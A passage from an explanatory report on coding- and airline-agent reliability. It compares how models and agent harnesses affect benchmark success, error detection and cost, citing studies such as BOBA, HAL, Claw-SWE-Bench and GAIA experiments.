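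Incoherence can rise even as an agent makes fewer errors. By the formula above, an agent that improves from 50% to 90% on every task makes a fifth as many errors, while the incoherent share rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Repetition can also reduce the errors that remain. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. As they point out, though, an agent acting in the world usually can't try again. An airline could use repetition to check what a fare rule means, but not to correct a refund it has already paid.

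### Twenty requests in one codebase

Retrying also requires someone or something to notice that the first attempt was wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested whether coding agents notice their own mistakes. The two Amazon researchers turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, with the code as its earlier work had left it. Hidden tests graded every step, but the agent never saw the results.

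When the agents worked on one request at a time, starting from sound code, they completed about 95% of requests. When they worked through chains of requests, the final code passed every test in only 51% of chains, and only 39% of chains reached that result without a failed request or a broken test along the way. The 39% is close to the roughly 36% (0.95²⁰) expected if each of 20 requests had an independent 95% chance of success.

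| Model | Chains completed | Completed with no failure on the way | Completed in at least one of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 60.0% |

Cuadron and Gupta emphasise how far all ten models fell short, but their results also show that capability helps a great deal. The share of chains without any failure doubled between Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, and Opus 5.5, which it released that September.

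GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3-Flash resemble the earlier Agents A and B. Their averages are close, but Astra tends to fail on the same chains each time, while GLM-5.3-Flash completes many more chains if it gets eight attempts. A company with good tests might prefer GLM-5.3-Flash, but without tests it couldn't tell which attempt had succeeded.

The agents' main weakness was that they rarely found their own mistakes. They submitted work once it passed tests they had written themselves, but passing those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. After an error, the next request failed about twice as often. Requests that follow a failure tend to be harder, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when the agent started from the original developers' code. Poor code was not the cause, because when the agent's earlier work had passed every check, later requests succeeded only one point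 less often on average than they did on human code.

Adding a second model as reviewer didn't solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta gave each of the ten models 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and the models judged correctly 53% of the time. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. Even if one of these seven had accepted every correct implementation, its approval would have multiplied the odds that the work was right by at most 1.3, compared with 19 for the good refund checker described earlier. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct implementations.

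Switching to a different general-purpose harness did not help either. The main experiment used mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness. Four of the models also ran in Codex CLI, OpenHands and pi, where they completed no more chains, and often fewer, and failed at largely the same requests. None of those harnesses supplied what was missing, an independent test of what the user had asked for.

Even a crude version of that test helped. When the agent learned only that verification had failed and had one chance to repair the work, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of chains in which a working test broke. More specific feedback worked better. For two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of saying only that the work had failed. Upgrading from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 raised completion by 27.5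 percentage points, so in this experiment a much better model helped more than the least informative check.

The benchmark covers only Python, many of the projects are small, and language models wrote the requests. Three of the Claude models, including Opus 5.5, could reproduce some of the projects' code from memory. They did not complete measurably more chains in the projects they had memorised, but the data can't rule out an effect.

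### Which kinds of reliability have improved

The evidence that more capable models are more reliable is strongest for average success on a fixed task, compliance with rules and calibration. Robustness to rewording has also improved, but modestly and unevenly. An airline that upgrades its model can reasonably expect fewer wrong refunds and broken rules, but it still has to test for rare, expensive errors.

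The evidence on consistency is mixed. Rabanser and colleagues found little progress, but their measure can fall while a model improves. Cuadron and Gupta found that newer Claude models completed far more long chains without a failure. Consistency may well improve once a model is accurate enough at a particular job. Hägele and colleagues' results suggest this will take longest on tasks that need long reasoning or many actions.

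The clearest gap is in recognising failure. On GAIA, newer agents' confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and even the best current coding models were close to guessing when they reviewed finished work. The agreement between these results is more convincing because the tests measured different skills. τ-bench is the exception and the benchmark closest to refund work, so an airline should test how well an agent recognises failure on the airline's own claims before letting it decide which cases a supervisor sees. Until then, it is safer to choose those cases using simple cues such as the amount of money.

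## What changes when the same model runs in a different harness

Cuadron and Gupta tested models on long chains of coding requests. Switching to another general-purpose harness never helped, and one switch lowered GLM-5.3-Flash's completion rate by 29 percentage points. Other researchers who kept the model fixed have reported anything from no measurable difference to a gain of 52 points. The results conflict mostly because the researchers differed in what they compared, how often they repeated each run and whether they counted cost.

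### Large differences

Gundlach and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public record of AI agents' scores and costs. Their data cover 18 models on eight benchmarks, including coding, web browsing, scientific work and the τ-bench airline tasks. A model typically ran in two harnesses on each benchmark. One was written for that benchmark, and the other was HAL's generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

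Their regression compares how much models and harnesses explain:

1. Convert each accuracy score to log odds.
2. Predict it from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price. These explain about 52% of the variance (an adjusted R² of 0.519).
3. Add a separate term for each model and see how much more the equation explains.
4. Replace the model terms with a term for each harness and compare the two improvements.

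The harness terms added more than the model terms did. In the most extreme cases, a benchmark-specific harness matched the accuracy of a generalist harness at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching harnesses in those cases is worth roughly two years of progress in models.

The regression favours harnesses in one respect, because most of them ran on only one benchmark. A harness term can therefore fit that benchmark's results closely, whereas each model gets a single term for all eight benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that their results depend on using HAL's generalist harness as the baseline. Compared with a harness that has no tools, almost any other harness would look impressive. They describe the work as a first pass and had Claude Opus carry out the data analysis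 under their guidance.

In HAL's data, a harness can also help one model and hurt another. On GAIA, only about 58% of model pairs kept their relative order when the harness changed, little better than chance. By contrast, on a scientific programming benchmark, a harness in which the model debugs its own code consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, ran a more controlled comparison. They gave seven general-purpose harnesses the same 350 software bugs and feature requests, with the same time limit and no internet access beyond the connection to the model. Each of three models attempted every task three times in each harness. The table shows average success for six of the harnesses:

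| Harness | Qwen 3.6-flash | GLM 5.1 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 62.8% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 60.9% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 58.3% | 69.7% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 56.8% | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 52.5% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 38.5% | 62.9% | 71.5% |

The seventh was a version of GenericAgent that software had improved automatically using feedback from the test tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

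With Qwen, the best harness beat the worst by 24.3 points, though GenericAgent accounts for much of that gap. Among the other five harnesses, the gap was 10.3 points with Qwen, 5.6 with DeepSeek and 4.4 with GLM. The choice of model mattered more, since the best model beat the worst by 18 to 33 points in every harness shown. Several of the researchers work at TokenRhythm, which makes its own harness, but they left that harness out of this comparison.

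The gap was even wider for a much stronger model on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI, Astra's developer. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. The higher score matters more to a company that can use OpenAI's features.

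Harnesses also appear to have large effects on public leaderboard scores. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reconstructs which model and harness produced each entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard. It reports a median gap of 15.6 points between the best and worst harness for the same model, nearly three times the gap between repeated entries of the same model and harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that o4-mini's score on HAL differed by almost 48 points between two harnesses. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a spread of up to 28 points in Starace's study of GAIA. However, the SWE-bench entries came from different teams, and a team that spent months on its harness may also have tuned everything else more carefully.

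### Small differences

The best evidence that the harness has a small effect comes from *What Does a Harness Buy?*, by researchers at Shandong University. According to Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, the main experiment ran five models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, gives the model one tool, for running commands, and never condenses the conversation to save space. All five models attempted 45 of the hardest SWE-bench tasks, which take people from one hour to more than four, and two Qwen models attempted another 447.

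On the 447 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent scored within two points of each other with both Qwen models. An equivalence test also ruled out a true gap of more than five points, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

OpenCode trailed Claude Code by up to nine points. With one of the Qwen models, about half of that gap was associated with runs in which the model reached its 32,000-token output limit in the middle of a step and stopped, often before writing any code. The model hit the same limit in Claude Code, but Claude Code automatically prompted it to continue. That automatic prompt may therefore have mattered more than all the other differences between the two harnesses.

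On the 45 hard tasks, changing the harness reversed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same harness also reversed 13%.

The Shandong researchers ran Claude Opus 5 only in Claude Code, and removed parts of the harness instead. Removing either the file-editing tools or the command line changed the number of hard tasks it solved, out of 45, by at most one. Opus 5 did as well in a version of Claude Code from September 2025 as in the one released a year later, at 44% of the cost per attempt, partly because the old version leaves extended reasoning off by default. There was no sign that a year of work on the harness helped Opus 5 solve more of the tasks, though an experiment with only 45 tasks could have missed a moderate effect.

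Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, first repaired the benchmark. They fixed or discarded 480 of its 731 coding tasks, often because the grading software was faulty or the hidden tests required something that the instructions never mentioned. They then ran three open models on the remaining 642 tasks, including 51 hard ones:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Hard tasks solved, worst and best harness |
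|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 43 and 44 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 41 and 45 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 21 and 32 |

Across these runs, the task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the harness only 0.3%. But the scores were so close to 100% that neither a better harness nor a better model could raise them much. Small differences in success rate can still matter, because they can mean many more failures. Inkling failed on nearly twice as many tasks in Pi (15.9%) as in OpenCode (8.4%).

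Other comparisons had similar results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, running each combination once. The best and worst harnesses were 2 points apart with one model and 8 with the other. Dickson also describes HarnessTax, a Berkeley study of seven models in which the harness shifted success rates by only a few points. Outside coding, *BankerToolBench* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in three general-purpose harnesses on investment-banking work. The harness affected quality modestly and completion time substantially, and no harness was consistently best with both models.

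### How chance can look like a harness effect

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Repo*, asked agents to build complete programs from written specifications. The benchmark has 17 tasks, and an agent succeeds at one only if its program passes every hidden test. Four models ran in two harnesses, with one run per task:

| Model | Tasks solved in the developer's own harness | Tasks solved in OpenCode |
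|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 (Codex) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 (Claude Code) | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10 (Claude Code) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9 (Codex) | 6 |

A gap of three tasks out of 17, or 18 points, could be due to chance. Astra's two sets of runs gave different outcomes on only five tasks, with Codex ahead on four and OpenCode on one. If each of those five had been a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would have occurred 37.5% of the time. Opus 5.5 and Sol each had different outcomes on three tasks, all in the same direction for each model, which would have occurred 25% of the time. These gaps are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has fitted Codex especially well to its models, or that Claude Code hinders Opus 5.5.

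The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies tiny differences. Across the 17 tasks, Astra's programs passed an average of 99.8% of the hidden tests in Codex and 99.7% in OpenCode. Yang and colleagues say that the gaps reflect both the harness and ordinary variation between runs, and that their comparison was not controlled.

A simple formula gives the size of this variation. Suppose chance alone changes the outcome of a share d of n tasks when an agent repeats them. Each change is as likely to raise the second score as to lower it, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of

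√(d/n)

If d is 13%, as in the Shandong study's reruns, about 95% of chance differences will fall within 10 points either way on 50 tasks, and within about 3 points on 450 tasks. Vats and Golev's 8-point gap is within the 50-task range, so it could be due to chance. The 24-point gap in Claw-SWE-Bench, which comes from 350 tasks and three runs of each, is far too large to be chance.

The same caution applies to customer-service tests. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses on 15 of the τ-bench retail tasks. One model's score varied by 27 points across harnesses, a difference of only four tasks, and no model's gap was statistically significant. One harness came last with all three models, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

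Companies advertise smaller gains than these. According to Dickson, Zhipu AI claims that its harness beats Claude Code by 2.4 points with the same model. In another study he cites, the gap between the highest and lowest scores across ten reruns of an unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a larger gap, with three identical runs of OpenCode scoring 80%, 64% and 66%. A buyer who sees only one score for each harness can't tell whether a gain of two or three points is real.

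### Broken, minimal and competent baselines

Chance doesn't explain the largest gap. Zheng and colleagues connected OpenClaw to their benchmark in two ways, both times with GLM 5.1. In the first, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists every altered line with its exact position. In the second, it edited the files directly and ordinary software produced the patch. The success rate rose from 19.3% to 71.2%.

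The first version failed mostly on formatting. In 69% of tasks, the grading software couldn't apply the patch because of errors such as a wrong line number or a missing line break. About 62% of the patches it could apply solved the task, so the overall score of 19% greatly understated the model's programming ability. The 52-point gain therefore came from repairing a broken interface, and a company can expect a gain that large only if it has a similar fault to repair.

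mini-SWE-agent is a better baseline than its single tool suggests, because that tool runs commands, which lets a model search, edit and test code. The extra tools in Claude Code mostly offer other ways of doing the same things, so coding is an unusually hard field in which to show the value of an elaborate harness. A refund agent, by contrast, can't make up for missing tools if nobody has connected it to the booking system.

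Task length probably also matters. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole conversation and did as well as Claude Code on the 447 tasks, so those models apparently seldom needed help managing their context. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to remember what it learned many moves ago, and scores were 37 points higher with OpenAI's context-management features. Nobody has published a test that removes those features one at a time, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

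Internet access can also distort a comparison. When the Shandong researchers checked early runs with web access, they found that in 312 of 439 the agent had retrieved the original human-written fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and blocked the network. Zheng and colleagues found later versions of the code, including the correct fixes, inside some of their test files. Deleting these lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2. A harness with a web-search tool may therefore seem to produce better code than one without it just because it makes copying easier.

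### The same accuracy at a different price

Gundlach and colleagues' regression adjusts for price, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their conclusion that harnesses explain more than models and the 0.3% in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Suppose that spending ten times as much usually goes with an increase of one unit in the log odds of success, and that two harnesses both reach 50% accuracy but one costs a hundred times as much. The expensive harness would score two units lower in the regression, which is as large as the gap between 50% and 88% accuracy. Dan and colleagues would record no difference in success and report the cost separately. They found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, with about the same accuracy.

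In the Shandong study, the cost of a task with the same model varied by up to a factor of three between harnesses. One reason is the fixed text that a harness sends with each request, such as instructions and tool descriptions. Mini-SWE-agent sends only 829 tokens, while OpenCode sends about 7,000 and Claude Code about 16,600. An agent resends this text with the conversation at every step, so it adds to the cost each time. But the simplest harness isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 model calls per attempt, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and cost slightly more.

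Some published gaps in token use are far larger and deserve suspicion. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a harness called Goose. With Qwen, Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per step. That is less than mini-SWE-agent sends before the conversation begins, even though Vats and Golev describe Goose as a heavyweight harness that loads a list of the project's files at the start. Goose's counter may therefore leave out text that the agent sends repeatedly. They acknowledge that Goose reports its tokens differently but consider the ratio robust. It would be safer to treat the ratio as unconfirmed until somebody compares the actual bills.

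Other large gaps come from caching, in which a model provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when it is reused. *Identical Runs, Different Results* projects from a single comparison that one job would cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, a 23-fold difference. In a second case, with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code used the cache for at most 11% of its input, while the other harnesses used it for at least 83%. An earlier investigation attributed a similar failure to software that translated Claude Code's requests for another company's model. In the main comparison, the most expensive harness cost only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as the cheapest.

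Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, found that each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, at similar success rates. About half of the agents' actions in Claude Code were test runs, compared with 22% in Pi. The extra testing looks wasteful on the 24 tasks they used, most of which the agents solved easily, but it may be worthwhile on harder tasks. Dan and colleagues found that running tests after the last edit was associated with roughly double the odds of success for all three of their models, after controlling for harness and run length. This is a correlation, and agents may test more when a task is going well.

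A default setting can also account for much of a harness's cost. DeepSeek's harness requests heavy reasoning by default. Weinberger and Hozez cut Claude Sonnet 5's costs in that harness by 75% by controlling the reasoning effort. The same change saved about 19% in Claude Code. All 15 runs in the DeepSeek harness still succeeded, so a company could have made most of this saving without replacing anything.

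Harnesses also differ in how their agents fail, which matters for reliability but doesn't show in success rates or prices. In Vats and Golev's data, an agent that got stuck in Goose usually stopped without committing to a wrong solution. In OpenHands, 14 of 100 runs ended with the agent accepting plausible but incorrect work, compared with none in Goose or OpenCode. OpenCode's failures more often involved running out of time. An airline whose agent gives up on a refund can have staff handle it, but the airline loses money if the agent confidently approves the wrong amount.

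### What these comparisons leave out

Most of these studies swap one general-purpose harness for another and don't test domain-specific design, so they support only a narrow conclusion. If two well-built harnesses give a coding model the tools it needs, a company should usually expect similar success and choose based on cost, after checking for faults like OpenCode's output limit.

HAL comes closest to testing domain-specific design, since many of its harnesses were each written for a single benchmark. Most of these raised accuracy over the generalist harness, but some did so by using far more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues caution that many of these harnesses are still fairly general.

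The repair to OpenClaw is a better guide to what domain-specific work can do. Zheng and colleagues kept the model and the harness's internal loop but changed the format in which the agent had to deliver its work. An airline might have a similar problem if its agent writes refund instructions as free text that a payment system often misreads. Giving the agent a form with separate fields for the booking and the amount would fix that without a new model or general-purpose harness, but it wouldn't help if the agent chose the wrong amount.

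## Whether better models need less structure around them

A payment form with separate fields prevents formatting errors whichever model fills it in, but a stronger model might format the instruction correctly without the form. Brown and Cherny expect better models to make most structure redundant in this way. If they are right, the same structure should help less with each new model. Several researchers have measured this, with conflicting results.

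### One service built forty times

The clearest support for the prediction comes from *Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* by Naresh Jain (2026), whose company, Specmatic, makes tools for testing API contracts. An API is an interface through which programs call each other, and a contract is a machine-readable description of the requests and replies the API allows. Jain had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna each build the same online service ten times with contracts and checks and ten times without.

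The service sits between a shopping app and an ordering system. It must validate the requests and replies passing between them and, after a successful search, send the first product found to a message queue. Every agent started in its own workspace with the same detailed brief. Half of the agents also received the contracts, worked examples and tools for testing their code as they wrote it. Jain calls this addition a behavioural harness, though the agents without it still worked inside an ordinary harness, OpenAI's Codex. To be accepted, each finished service had to pass all 178 tests, which the agent had never seen.

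Sol passed all 178 tests in all ten runs, with and without the contracts and checks. Adding them raised the average cost of an accepted run from $0.406 to $2.679, multiplied token use by 10.5 and nearly tripled the time. With Luna, adding them raised the number of successful runs from three of ten to all ten, a difference that would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000. Those ten runs cost $0.273 each, a third less than Sol's runs without the contracts and checks.

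Luna's rejected versions still passed 94.8% of the functional checks, according to *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent that publishes as Foma. In one kind of failure, the service responded to a timed-out request with an error instead of a link for checking progress. In another, the code looked for an access key under the wrong name. Luna could evidently write the service, and the contracts helped it get such details right every time.

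For this job, either the contracts or the stronger model was enough on its own. Retrying might have been a third option. A team with good acceptance tests could rerun Luna until a version passed, which would take 3.3 attempts on average at three successes in ten. This would cost less than $0.273 only if each attempt cost under about eight cents.

Sol succeeded in all ten runs, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 26%, and no structure could have raised a perfect score. If Sol fails 5% of the time and the structure prevents every failure, the extra $2.27 per run is worth paying when a failed build costs more than about $45. Jain now recommends checking a strong model's work once at the end, which should be much cheaper than checking throughout, but he hasn't tested this.

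The experiment covers one new service with an unusually detailed brief, and the models ran at low reasoning effort. It also combines contracts, examples and tests, so it can't show which of them helped Luna. Jain's finding that Sol didn't need contracts is more credible because he has a commercial interest in them.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace made the same prediction before collecting any data, and his results went against it. He ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA's general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each of 53 Level 1 and 86 harder Level 2 questions. The first harness, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between thinking and acting. In the second, the model takes turns as a planner that divides up the task, an actor that carries out the steps and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using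 tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points:

| Model | Level 1, failed runs excluded | Level 2, failed runs excluded | Level 2, failed runs counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 17 |
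| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

At Level 1, the gap between harnesses shrank as the three Claude models got stronger, exactly as predicted. At Level 2, Opus, the strongest of the three, varied the most between harnesses, answering 56% of questions correctly in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace concludes that harness effects may not shrink as models improve.

The "failed runs" ended because Anthropic's service sometimes returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read. This mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two more structured harnesses at Level 2, where only about 80% of Opus's runs finished. Counting the failures as wrong answers penalises those harnesses for a software fault and halves Opus's gap to 14 points. But excluding them assumes that the lost questions were no harder than the rest, which is doubtful because the fault occurred when an agent fetched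 web pages. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The harnesses also had different tools. ReAct came with a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Those two had identical tools, and in Starace's statistical analysis they raised Opus's log odds of success by almost the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29. Nearly all of Opus's gap is therefore between ReAct and the other two, where the tools differed, and the search tool may have mattered more than planning or review. A search tool is also part of the environment, so this would still be a strong model gaining from a better environment. However, GPT-5.5 had the same difference in tools and gained little, so the tools can't be the whole explanation.

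Starace planned to run the models with extended reasoning but left it off because the costs were unpredictable. Extended reasoning let o1 do without most of Medprompt, so the planner may have done work that Opus would normally do itself. The study shows that a strong model can still gain from structure on hard tasks, but the gain for Opus would probably be smaller than 28 points with reasoning on.

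The cheapest good choice on Level 2 was Gemini with the planner and executor, which answered 86% of questions correctly at $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet with the planner, actor and rater cost $1.20 per correct answer.

### Developers' own harnesses and a generic one

Ramp, the financial-software company, compared coding models in their developers' own harnesses with the same models in a generic harness that offers only a command line. A blogger then reanalysed Ramp's data to see whether stronger models lost less in the generic harness. micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, lists the three largest losses and the three smallest. The index is Artificial Analysis's composite measure of model intelligence:

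| Model | Intelligence index | Own harness | Generic harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, a straight line relating the change to the index had an R² of 0.304, so the index accounts for about 30% of the variation. The p-value was 0.051, so if no relationship existed, one at least this strong would appear by chance about once in 20 times. micjm says the analysis was run only once, not several times with the best result kept. But micjm first noticed the pattern in Ramp's chart and then tested it on the same numbers, so the p-value overstates the evidence. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere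 from about zero to 0.85.

Individual models also fit the line poorly. Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index, yet Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost 0.8. The models' own harnesses differ, so a small loss may mean that the model is adaptable or that its own harness isn't very good. Opus 5.5 did better without its own harness. The reanalysis is a reason to run a larger test, but it shouldn't be the only basis for a purchase.

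Two other comparisons suggest that the strongest models lose little in an unfamiliar harness. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran 80 private coding tasks in developers' own harnesses and a neutral one. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The small average difference for Opus combined two opposite results, with Anthropic's harness 9 points behind on repository work and 24 points ahead on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi chose that split after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

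*Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale*, from the data company Snowflake, tests agents on 65 past changes to the company's own code. Claude Opus 5 had similar pass rates in four harnesses. The weaker Haiku 5.5 passed more trials in an experimental mode of Snowflake's harness than in Claude Code. Snowflake has an interest in its harness doing well, but the pattern is similar to Jain's.

### Floors, ceilings and harder tasks

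Scores on SWE-bench fit the prediction that better models need less structure fairly well. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* collects published results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of tasks, depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. The best harness more than doubled the older model's odds of success compared with the worst, but raised the newer models' odds by only about a quarter. The harness's effect on the newer models may be even smaller, because the lowest of their scores belongs to Opus 4 and the others to Opus 4.5.

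In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models in the minimal mini-SWE-agent and the more elaborate OpenCode. On bug repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank as the models got stronger. But on two more open-ended benchmarks, one of which requires agents to write whole programs, stronger models benefited more from OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that only a capable model can make use of a complex workflow on such tasks.

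Their study shares two problems with others already described. They switched off extended reasoning and used the bug-repair benchmark SWE-bench Pro before Dan and colleagues repaired it. Faulty tasks may therefore have lowered the strongest models' scores and made OpenCode look less useful to those models.

Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. File tools and helper agents designed for the task gave the most stable gains. Helper agents with general software roles sometimes lowered scores, as did automatically shortening the conversation. With all the components together, Qwen3.7-Max scored 7.4 points higher at writing programs than with mini-SWE-agent alone.

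Very weak models may fail in almost any harness, which is the opposite problem from Sol's perfect score. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested five harnesses with four models that run on an ordinary graphics card, ranging from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Of 357 runs, 127 produced none of the files the task required, and 85 of those ended without any error. In mini-SWE-agent, which works well with strong models, 69% of runs produced nothing.

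The researchers' own harness, Mingbird, had the highest average score at every model size. One Mingbird rule, which stops the agent from repeating an action, added 0.41 to the smallest model's score on a scale from 0 to 1, but switching off six final checks on the agent's work made no clear difference at any size. Wang and Huang decline to say whether Mingbird's advantage grows or shrinks as models get larger. Its lead over a rival harness can seem to grow with model size if the rival fails with every small model, and the lead seems to shrink if the largest model scores close to the maximum in several harnesses.

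A simple calculation shows how floors and ceilings can produce both patterns. Suppose that some structure, like the earlier refund checker, multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor, k. A model that succeeds with probability p on its own then succeeds with probability

kp / (1 − p + kp)

The gain in percentage points is largest when p = 1/(1 + √k). With k = 4, this is one in three:

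| Success without structure | Success with structure | Gain in points | Share of failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 | 13% |
| 33% | 67% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7 | 73% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 | 75% |

Comparing the first two models suggests that better models gain more from structure, while comparing the last two suggests that they gain less, even though the structure works equally well for all four. Real structure won't have the same k for every model, but the example shows why a finding about "stronger models" means little without their starting scores.

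Starting scores depend on the difficulty of the task as well as on the model. With ReAct, Opus 4.7 answered about 83% of GAIA's Level 1 questions correctly, so no harness could have added more than about 17 points. It scored 56% on Level 2, which left much more room to improve. GPT-6 Sol might also gain from contracts on a service ten times as complicated as Jain's. Structure therefore adds the fewest points when a model already passes nearly every run, and a model that does so on one task will fail more often on a harder one.

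Theory also helps explain why the same harness can be redundant for one job and necessary for another. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model may be able to carry out each step of a harness's procedure but be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. Wang and Huang cite theoretical work in which a larger model, an easier task or a longer chain of reasoning removes this limitation.

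Structure designed for one model's weakness can become redundant sooner than other structure. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as its context filled up, and that summarising the conversation didn't solve the problem. Its engineers therefore had the harness start a fresh agent with notes written by the previous one. A model without that tendency would gain little from the change but would still have to write the notes.

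A refund agent's work stays fairly constant in difficulty, so an airline can expect to remove some instructions and worked examples as models improve, once it has tested each new model without them. But a check can be worth keeping even when it adds little accuracy. At 99% accuracy, a check that adds only 0.7 points still prevents three quarters of the remaining wrong refunds, as the last column of the table shows. If the airline later gives the agent strike claims as well, it may need to restore some of the structure it removed.

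### Models that write harnesses

A capable model can also build structure, which complicates the question of whether it needs any. *Meta-Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a program that a coding agent can improve while the model inside it stays the same:

1. The coding agent reads the code of earlier harnesses, their scores and the full records of their runs.
2. It diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new version.
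3. Software tests the new version and stores its code, score and records for the next round.

According to *Agent Harness*, an online guide, a harness found by automated search classified text 7.7 points more accurately than one of the best earlier methods, using a quarter of the tokens. On 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems, a harness found the same way raised average accuracy by 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. This matters to buyers because it means some automatically designed structure can remain useful after they change models.

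Later tests are less favourable to this kind of automated search. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared it with simpler methods, such as making several attempts in the original harness, on command-line tasks with comparable budgets. The search was not consistently better, and its advantage did not carry over to new tasks.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that most of the gains from searching for a better harness come from fitting it to the tasks used in the search, or from spending more computing power on each answer. On one benchmark, extra computing power without the new harness reproduced 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5. More of the gain was real on SWE-bench, where the search produced a reusable safeguard that gives the agent feedback on its actions, along with a rule about the size of code changes that suited only that benchmark.

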